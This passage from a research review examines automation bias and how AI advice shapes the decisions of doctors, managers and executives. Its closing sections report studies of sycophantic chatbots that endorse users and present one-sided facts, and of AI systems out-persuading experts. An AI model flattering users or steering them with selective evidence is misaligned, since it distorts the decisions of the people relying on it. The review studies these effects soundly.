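In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. This is compatible with Skitka's finding that crews who knew about the errors still followed more than two in six wrong instructions. But a short explanation reduced the number they followed by a third, which is a worthwhile improvement.

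The cockpit experiments are more than 25 years old, and their tasks differ from strategic decisions. Directors have days to act, while pilots had seconds, which should make checking easier. But the students could check a gauge that was always right, and directors have no such gauge for the value of a company.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical diagnosis is closer to strategic judgment, because doctors have to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct,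 so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstate the harm, because they also include the benefit of right suggestions. Measuring the harm alone would require the same radiologists' ratings without any suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong for 12 of the 40 scans, so the study tested a poor system that looked like a good one.

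Doctors have also followed wrong advice outside simulations. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of these cases, a far lower rate than among the radiologists. In 10% of the cases, patients were given heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they didn't need.

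A 2025 trial with language models tested whether training in AI protects doctors from relying on it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

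Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. The physicians chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Every physician in the trial had finished the AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It does show that doctors who have taken such a course can still be misled by AI errors, even when they are free to ignore the advice. As with the radiologists, there was no group without AI, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice.

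However, doctors don't always follow a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, gave some of its 50 physicians access to one and the rest only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which a model modestly improved physicians' performance, and suggests that the benefits may be larger when doctors also get AI training.

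The two trials' results may differ because the advice reached the physicians in different ways. In Pakistan, they could open a finished recommendation, while in the 2024 trial they were given a general tool and had to decide what to ask it and what to do with the reply. An AI-written board paper is more like the finished recommendation.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (probably meaning ten times the odds), while incorrect support made people significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

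### Public officials and national security

Evidence on officials is less alarming. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments found no sign that people followed a prediction from an algorithm more than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been more careful because they took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to accuse families wrongly of childcare benefit fraud. The comparison also doesn't rule out that officials follow both sources too readily.

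*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists harms from automation bias that range from false legal accusations to deaths. To study who is most susceptible, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an AI (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the study offers little direct evidence about military officers. But it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an executive more likely to defer to it, by replacing suspicion with trust before she knows how the system fails.

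### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, which means handing over one part of a task, such as a calculation, while still reasoning about the rest. Their research at the Wharton School covered 1,372 people in total. People followed wrong AI answers about 80% of the time, but that figure comes only from the first experiment, and only from the puzzles on which they chose to ask the AI.

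In that experiment, 359 participants worked on seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a classic puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Of the participants, 238 could use a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, to others.

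People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Including the puzzles where they didn't open the chat, they adopted the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time.

Even that overstates the damage, because people without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably fell for the same tempting answers. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. It was 45.8% without AI, and access to the chatbot raised it to 71.0% when the AI was right (a gain of 25 percentage points) and lowered it to 31.5% when the AI was wrong (a loss of 14). If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would raise their average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a better system can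 be the best policy.

Participants could not tell whether the chatbot's answers were right or wrong. Those with access to it were more confident in their own answers than those without (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong AI answers rose. Executives may likewise feel more confident after consulting an AI advisor, whether or not its advice is right.

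In another of the experiments, about half of the 450 online participants were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which matters for executives because they are well paid but get little feedback.

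The term "surrender" describes what goes on in a person's mind, but the experiments mainly recorded answers, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer. The participants also weren't experts. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, though not reliably in the second. On the other hand, anyone could check these puzzles with a pencil in a minute or two, which an executive can't do with a sales forecast.

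### When experts defer and when they discount

The experiments on advice and on automation put people in different positions. The national security professionals who gave an algorithm's forecasts little weight had first written down their own, so they had already done some thinking and had an answer to defend. The flight simulator and mammogram experiments didn't require a first answer, so participants could go straight from the machine's output to a decision. The professionals also had no experience with the algorithm, while the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The same expert could therefore discount a new forecasting tool and accept a familiar system's output without checking it.

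The table lists the conditions that push experts each way. The last column is an inference from how boards and executives work, because none of the experiments in this section tested them.

| Condition | More deference | More discounting | Likely position of executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Other tasks compete for attention | There is time for a separate analysis | Deference, because papers are long and time is short |
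| First view | The machine's output comes first | People commit to their own answer first | Deference, unless they record a view before reading |
| Visible errors | Errors stay hidden | People have watched the machine fail | Deference, because strategic errors surface late |
| Speed of feedback | Slow, so wrong advice goes unnoticed | Fast, and recent advice was wrong | Deference |
| Ease of checking | Checking is difficult or costly | Evidence is close at hand | Deference on forecasts, less on facts |
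| Confidence in one's own skill | Low | High | Discounting in a familiar industry, deference outside it |
| Who gets the blame | People can blame the machine | People answer for the result themselves | Unclear |

Workload is different from time pressure. The simulator's joystick task drew attention away from the gauges throughout the flight. Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in an experiment with 485 people, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline made them less accurate, but they consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answers no more often than the other participants did. An extra hour may therefore not help directors much if they spend it on other agenda items.

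Confidence is the condition most likely to lead one person both to underuse a system when it is right and to overuse it when it is wrong. The pump company's director, who has spent thirty years in the industry, may reject a sound forecast of pump sales because it contradicts her experience. She may also accept an error in the same analysis's section on the target's software business, because she knows too little about software to have her own view. Her overall weight of advice could look moderate even though she made both mistakes.

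The effect of blame on checking is harder to predict. A chief executive is held responsible for a failed acquisition no matter who recommended it, which should encourage her to check the recommendation, though the evidence on accountability is mixed. But if she overrules a written recommendation and is wrong, there is a record that she was warned, whereas if she follows it and the deal fails, she can point to the analysis that supported it. If the board punishes the first failure more than the second, following the AI advisor is safer for her career even when she doubts its advice.

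## What happens when managers and executives are given AI advice

Few executives work under the same conditions as pilots and doctors, so researchers have also tested AI advice on people who manage companies, projects or teams. In these experiments, AI advice raised managers' confidence more reliably than it improved their decisions. Most of the experiments used hypothetical investments, small startups or share prices, because no company would let researchers choose its acquisitions at random.

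### Whether executives prefer advice from AI

Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a hypothetical scenario about investing in research and development. In one version the advice came from an AI system, and in the other it came from people. When the advice came from AI, executives viewed the investment more favorably and thought the decision was better. They trusted the AI advisor more than the human one and assumed that a process involving AI was more structured, which helped explain the difference.

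Keding and Meissner call this overreliance, but the investment was invented and had no outcome, so the experiment can't show that anyone followed advice they should have rejected. It shows algorithm appreciation among senior people, unlike the experiment with national security professionals, who had first committed to their own forecasts. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so many of the executives were probably reacting to the idea of an AI advisor, with little experience of using one.

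In another study by the same researchers, 140 American senior executives considered whether to invest in a technology that could open up new business opportunities. According to MIT Sloan's *Same AI Advice Prompts Executives to Make Entirely Different Choices*, they all learned that an AI system had recommended investing, then said how likely they were to do so and how much they would commit. ESCP Business School's *To successfully integrate AI into strategic decision-making processes* reports that some invested up to 18% more than others on the same advice, depending on their decision-making style. That figure is hard to interpret without a group that got the same advice from a person, because some executives spend more freely than others whoever advises them.

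### Forecasts after ChatGPT and after talking to peers

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, a prediction that could soon be checked against the actual price. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone made a second forecast.

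People who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while people who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, and the peer groups became less likely to. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but this is an indirect measure, because someone may have copied a figure with decimals from the chatbot.

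The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because every forecast was for the same stock one month ahead, so whether optimism helped or hurt depended on how Nvidia's price moved that month. If the price had risen faster than participants expected, the same upward revision would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate. Thirty people who each forecast ten unrelated stocks would have provided much better evidence about accuracy than 300 people forecasting one.

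The rise in optimism is easier to believe because other research gives a reason to expect it. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models extend recent trends too far when they forecast short-term returns, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. Nvidia's share price had been climbing steeply, so its chart would have made extending the trend too far more likely.

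Part of the gap between the two groups may reflect the benefits of discussion more than any harm from AI, since pooling several people's views usually cancels some of their errors. The experiment had no group that forecast twice without consulting anyone. Its version of ChatGPT had no live market data, which current systems can look up.

### Strategic plans written with AI

In the largest experiment, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), managers wrote a strategy themselves. The researchers recruited 976 managers in the United States and Britain in December 2024 through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. The managers watched a three-minute video about a method that treats a strategy as a theory of how a business will create value. Each then wrote at least 250 words on how to build a profitable technology startup that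 would cut restaurant food waste by half within five years. They estimated the plan's chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

Everyone then revised their plan. One group worked alone, and another could chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A third could chat with Aristotle, a system the researchers had built on GPT-4o. Aristotle sends each request either to an assistant that drafts plans using the method or to one that explains and coaches. Both chat windows were labeled Aristotle so that participants would have the same expectations. Two experts scored the quality of every first and second version from 1 to 5, without knowing which group a plan came from.

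Managers were optimistic before any AI was involved, giving their first plans an average 63% chance of success. Those who revised alone raised their estimate by about 5 points. The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI than without it. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the AI had no effect.

| Managers | System | Expected success (percentage points) | Confidence (1–7) | Expert-rated quality (1–5) |
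|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | GPT-4o | +1.7 | +0.21* | +0.26* |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3* | +0.23* | −0.03 |
| 184 with at least ten years in management | GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| 184 with at least ten years in management | Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.39* | +0.42* |
| 113 with doctorates | GPT-4o | +4.7* | +0.12 | +0.55 |
| 113 with doctorates | Aristotle | +8.4* | −0.06 | +0.16 |

Managers who used GPT-4o became more confident, and their plans improved. The experts' estimate of the plans' chance of success rose by 6.2 points, more than the managers' estimate did, so there is little sign that GPT-4o made managers overconfident. Aristotle's users became more optimistic and more confident, but their plans did not improve on average, according to the experts.

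According to the abstract, experienced managers improved their plans with Aristotle "without confidence inflation", while highly educated managers gained confidence without improving. The subgroup results don't support that contrast. Experienced managers wrote better plans, but their confidence also rose by 0.39, more than in the full sample, which may have been justified by the better plans. Managers with doctorates didn't become more confident, but they gave their plans a much higher chance of success even though the plans hadn't clearly improved.

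Even the gain for experienced managers is uncertain. The estimate comes from 184 people divided among three groups, and the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from almost zero to about 0.8. It is also one of many comparisons in the paper, and it isn't clearly larger than the 0.20 that the same subgroup gained with GPT-4o.

The chat records offer a possible explanation. Participants sent about two messages on average, and 39% sent only one. Among managers with doctorates, 64% of those with Aristotle sent only one message, compared with 34% of those with GPT-4o, and they often handed over the whole task. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine what they had written. This fits the idea that Aristotle helped people who used it to test their own thinking. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for criticism may have been better strategists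 anyway.

The experiment measured quality by the experts' opinions of a short text. Nobody built the startups, and a chatbot can improve how a plan reads without improving the business. Two other language models also scored the plans, but their exact scores matched the experts' only slightly more often than chance. Camuffo and colleagues deliberately gave their system a hard test, using an easy business problem and only three of Aristotle's ten assistants, so the average result is weak evidence of what the full version could do.

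### Broader analysis without clearly better foresight

People hope AI advice will bring up things executives would have overlooked. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 348 people from the same online panel who said they had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. Participants watched pitch videos for two startups that had sought crowdfunding on Kickstarter in 2023. They listed each startup's strengths and weaknesses as an investor would see them, then picked the one they expected to do better. The startup selling a water bottle with a filter had succeeded, and the one selling a charging and storage device for power sockets had failed.

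About half the participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and about half had only three minutes to evaluate each startup. The researchers sorted the strengths and weaknesses into ten categories, such as costs and market size, and counted how many each participant covered for the two startups.

| | No AI, unlimited time | AI, unlimited time | No AI, three minutes | AI, three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
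| Categories covered | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Picked the successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| Information overload (higher is worse) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Sense of ownership of the analysis | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

With unlimited time, people who used the chatbot covered more than twice as many categories, though in less detail. The share of their points about something other than customers, such as costs or competition, rose from 17% to 42%. But this result partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to organize its answers by the same kind of criteria they used to measure breadth.

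The differences in correct picks could be due to chance, but the results don't show that AI made no difference. When the timed and untimed groups are combined, 58% of people without AI and 65% of people with it picked the right startup, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18. The researchers had told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, so it could organize what participants had already seen but add little to it. Newer models working alone have predicted Kickstarter results better than experienced managers did, and might have helped more as advisors.

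People using AI also felt more overloaded, even with unlimited time, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. The group with both the chatbot and a deadline felt the most time pressure, so the chatbot seems to have given them more to process. Poor recall could matter in the boardroom, where a director has to defend or question an analysis without the software in front of her.

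The stage at which people start using AI may matter too. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, an INSEAD working paper, reports a randomized trial in which 305 MBA students generated strategic options. Students with a language model came up with more options. Their options were less strategically focused if they had also used the model earlier to define the problem, but not if they used it only to generate and evaluate ideas. The researchers suggest that the model's description of the problem anchored everything that followed. If the pump company's managers ask an AI system how to grow, its answer may determine whether they ever consider staying the same size and raising margins.

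The order in which people see AI advice can also affect what they choose. The Strategy Science Conference's *Session Program* (2026) includes a field experiment by Cyrille Grumbach, Jacqueline Ng Lane and Georg von Krogh in which 353 people evaluated proposed innovations. Evaluators who saw AI recommendations about feasibility first and novelty second selected more innovative solutions on average, while the opposite order produced a wider spread in how innovative the selected solutions were. Compared with a fixed explanation, an interactive chatbot also widened the spread but lowered the average. Someone who designs a company's evaluation process can therefore influence which projects the company funds without changing the advice.

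Broader analysis also makes more work for the people who check it. The same conference program describes research by Moshe Barach and colleagues on about 210,000 hospital scan reports, which junior radiologists drafted and senior ones corrected. With AI, the juniors raised more topics, and the seniors kept useful points that the juniors might otherwise have missed. But the seniors also had to make more corrections. A board may face the same trade-off if managers using AI send it longer lists of risks and opportunities, and it has no more time to sort good points from bad.

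### AI in real executive meetings

Unlike these experiments, *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) covers executives deciding the future of their own company. Researchers spent a year in executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool sneakers with $85 million in revenue. Its major decisions at the time included whether to close its Austrian factory and outsource all production, sell a sewing plant in Slovakia and enter the American market.

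Before meetings, the researchers gave ChatGPT the agenda and asked what the executives should discuss. During meetings, they asked it about points as they came up, such as what else an underused production line could make. Afterwards, they asked it the executives' remaining questions. The executives found the answers obvious or clichéd when the researchers simply entered the agenda or a question, but much more useful when someone with strategy experience and no special knowledge of the firm guided the conversation.

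The researchers were surprised that the executives liked the delays ChatGPT caused. The team had worked together for decades and could nearly finish each other's sentences. The interruptions made them stop and consider other options. This helped most in the debate about the factory, which had stood beside the headquarters for more than 50 years and was hard to discuss calmly.

However, the executives also began to count on ChatGPT to catch whatever they had missed. Before one announcement, it produced a long list of matters to settle but left out the legal implications. Stadler and Reeves think the executives might normally have raised these themselves, but the list looked complete and nobody did. The executives found a solution afterwards. This was an error of omission like those in the flight simulator, but it came from a long list rather than an alarm that failed to sound, and a longer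 list may make it harder to notice what is missing.

The trial is suggestive evidence at best. It covered one family firm, had no comparison group and measured success mainly through interviews with the two brothers who run the company. Nobody can tell whether Giesswein would have decided differently without ChatGPT, or whether its decisions were good.

*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) reports a slightly larger field study, with 32 managers at three Taiwanese firms. It compared an ordinary scenario-planning workshop, where people imagine several possible futures, with one that used generative AI. Managers saw the AI version as more efficient, and it produced a wider range of options. The larger experiments also found this breadth, but the study doesn't show whether any of the resulting strategies were better.

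### The gap between confidence and quality

Researchers used "confidence" to mean different things in these experiments. Keding and Meissner asked how good a decision seemed. The Nvidia researchers counted the decimal places in forecasts. Camuffo and colleagues asked separately about a plan's chance of success and about confidence in the plan, since someone can be quite sure that a plan has only a 20% chance. Among the managers with doctorates, one measure rose without the other.

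Overconfidence means being more confident than one's accuracy justifies. Measuring it properly requires asking people directly how confident they are and comparing their answers with many outcomes. None of these management experiments did both. The Nvidia experiment measured confidence only indirectly and had a real outcome for just one stock. The food-waste experiment measured confidence well but had no outcomes. The clearest evidence that AI makes people overconfident still comes from the chatbot puzzles described earlier.

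Fluent explanations from an AI advisor can make a plan seem more convincing to its author than it should, but the GPT-4o group in the food-waste experiment shows that this is not inevitable. Managers who revised their plans alone also became more optimistic.

The harm the gap does depends on the decision. Suppose buying the competitor would add $150 million to the pump company's value if it works and destroy $100 million if it doesn't. The purchase is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. A director who correctly puts the chance at 38% should vote no. If working with an AI system raises her estimate by 3.3 points, the average effect of Aristotle, she votes for a deal with an expected loss of $5 million. A rise of 8.4 points, as among managers with doctorates, could lead her to vote for a deal with a 32% chance of success and an expected loss of $20 million.

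These losses are small for a $400 million purchase, because a modest rise in optimism changes only close decisions. The larger danger is that a confident director stops looking for errors and turns down an independent review that would have been worth its cost.

### How far managers stand in for chief executives

The two experiments with the most detailed results recruited from an online panel. Participants in the food-waste experiment averaged four years in management, and the researchers dropped 373 of the 1,349 for failed checks or inconsistent answers. In the Kickstarter experiment, 110 of the 348 participants described themselves as top-level employees, but each received only £3.50 for taking part. The panel's approval ratings show that people complete studies properly, but don't prove that they hold the jobs they claim.

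Chief executives usually know their industry well. They have staff who can check an analysis and days or weeks to think about it, and they can lose their job over a bad decision. This might make them harder to mislead than someone paid a small amount to write about food waste. But heavy workloads and slow feedback make them easier to mislead. The evidence on seniority is mixed. Experienced managers seemed to use Aristotle more critically, but the senior executives in Keding and Meissner's study preferred AI advice to human advice.

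Findings about AI systems should carry over to executives better than estimates of how much the advice affects people. A model that extends a price trend too far or leaves out a legal problem does so whoever is reading, although newer models may make fewer such mistakes. How much the advice would raise a chief executive's confidence is much less certain, and an average from an online panel is only a rough guide.

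A more realistic trial from Bocconi University in Milan is under way, scheduled for April and May 2026 with at least 400 experienced managers in medical technology and biotechnology. It is listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of their experiments in advance. The managers evaluate a real acquisition using web search alone, or web search plus either GPT-5.4 or Aristotle. They decide whether to buy, name the most they would pay and estimate the chance of a positive return.

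The trial's original design relied on expert ratings of the managers' reasoning. The researchers changed it so they could compare the managers' probabilities with what happens to the acquired business, judged by seven objectives the board set. That would address the main weakness of the food-waste experiment, but the deal closed in November 2025 and the objectives cover three years, so the most important results won't be available before late 2028. They will also cover only one acquisition, and if it goes well, the most optimistic managers will look like the best judges.

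## How fluent explanations, flattery and framing shift a decision

A director who receives only a valuation of $400 million can accept, reject or adjust it. A conversational AI advisor also gives her reasons, responds to her opinion of the deal, answers her objections and often determines which alternatives she considers. Any of these can shift her decision, whether or not the recommendation is sound. Researchers have mostly studied these effects in students and members of the public. The study with participants most like executives tested management consultants.

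### The MIT Solve experiment

The best evidence on the effect of reasons comes from a field experiment on a real selection process at MIT Solve, an MIT program that runs competitions for ventures tackling social problems. Its 2024 health competition drew 531 entries, and staff usually reject about half at a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues picked 48 entries at random and had 228 people screen them. The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve's own staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 outsiders, mostly business undergraduates.

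Screeners applied five criteria to each entry, with a two-and-a-half-minute timer. Three criteria were factual, such as whether the venture had at least a prototype. The other two called for judgment, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 had assessed every entry in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a short written rationale. All screeners could read the full entries. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions.

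Screeners who couldn't see GPT-4's recommendation matched it 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% among those who saw the recommendation and 75% among those who also saw reasons. Overall, the recommendation had a large effect and the reasons added little, but the reasons mattered a great deal for one kind of decision.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Same decision, no AI | Same decision, recommendation only | Same decision, recommendation with reasons |
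|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a judgment criterion | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected an entry on a judgment criterion, its recommendation alone raised screeners' agreement by 20.3 percentage points, and giving reasons raised it by another 11.5. On factual criteria, the reasons made no detectable difference. This may be because a screener can look up whether a prototype exists but can't easily check a judgment like "not good enough", which a well-written paragraph makes sound settled. A director would have the same difficulty checking an AI report's claim that an acquisition target's management is weak.

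To test whether greater compliance led to better selections, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with MIT Solve judges' ratings of the same entries. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of AI help improved screeners' choices, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. The newest version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. It is therefore unclear whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no AI help, but no version found that adding reasons improved the selections.

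GPT-4's reasons did the most harm when it had wrongly rejected good entries. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners overruled these rejections 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time when they also saw the reasons. These figures come from an interview and may depend on a few cases, since GPT-4 rejected only 28 entries in all.

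The AI's reasons swayed experts about as much as outsiders. Léonard Boussioux, another of the researchers, says in Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing. By contrast, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch an AI's errors in skin cancer diagnosis. Perhaps expertise helps more when there is a right answer to recognize. If so, an executive's experience may help her catch a wrong figure in an acquisition report more than a wrong judgment about whether the two companies would fit together.

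### Reasons that people can check

A language model's rationale is not a reliable record of how it reached its recommendation. Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible narratives that fit the model's output. A director can check the facts in a rationale, but she can't assume that those facts produced the recommendation or that the recommendation would change if one of them were false.

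Experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues suggest that a plain number may sometimes be safer than a fluent explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught an AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% of the time when they saw only the model's estimate of its chance of being right. The researchers first warned of a "persuasion paradox", but they later dropped that phrase and reported that the differences in catching errors fell just short of statistical significance, so they could be due to chance. They now conclude that no single kind of support works for every task.

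Whether an explanation helps people check an AI's answer seems to depend on how much work it saves them. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading the passage or studying the AI's explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

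For the pump company, "the largest customer's contract expires in March (page 14)" is a useful reason because a director can confirm it in a minute. "The target has a resilient customer base" takes days to verify, so she will probably believe it or ignore it without checking.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. If a director says she likes an acquisition and asks an AI system to assess it, the answer may reflect her opinion as well as the evidence.

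In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. The evidence of dependence comes from what people said they would do, and the conflicts were personal.

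Sycophancy can mislead people even when every statement is true. Suppose the pump company's finance director thinks the purchase has a 60% chance of paying off, and tells a chatbot that he favors it. The chatbot gives him three accurate facts that support the deal. If the facts were independent and each were twice as likely to turn up for a good deal as for a bad one, his odds should rise from 3:2 to 12:1, a 92% chance. But a sycophantic system would have found three supportive facts about a bad deal too, so the facts aren't evidence that this deal is good, and he should stay at 60%.

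Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this mechanism in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from an AI. People who received unbiased examples of the rule found it about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic.

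In political conversations, too, which facts a chatbot presents seems to matter more than whether it praises the user. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbot's one-sided facts explained the change in views, while its validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation. People also thought this chatbot was unbiased. An executive who watches only for compliments could therefore miss the problem, because a dry, professional memo can be just as one-sided. If two directors on opposite sides of the acquisition each consult a chatbot in private, both may arrive at the meeting more certain than before.

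However, people don't always prefer an advisor that reaches the same conclusion they would. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 online participants and showed them three AI advisors' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job. The first advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favored and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

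When participants chose which advisor to ask, they picked the third most often, in 40% of cases. This may mean that people want to hear a different conclusion, which would be encouraging, but it also suggests how an advisor could get people to consider almost any recommendation. If a director cares most about protecting jobs, a system could present the acquisition as the way to keep the factories open, or present rejecting it as the way to avoid layoffs. The experiment measured which advisor people preferred, so it doesn't show that they would have changed their decisions. The preference also weakened when participants considered giving the advisors new tasks. They chose no advisor 12% of the time when the task was consultation, and 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf.

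### Persuasion

AI systems can also change people's minds by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

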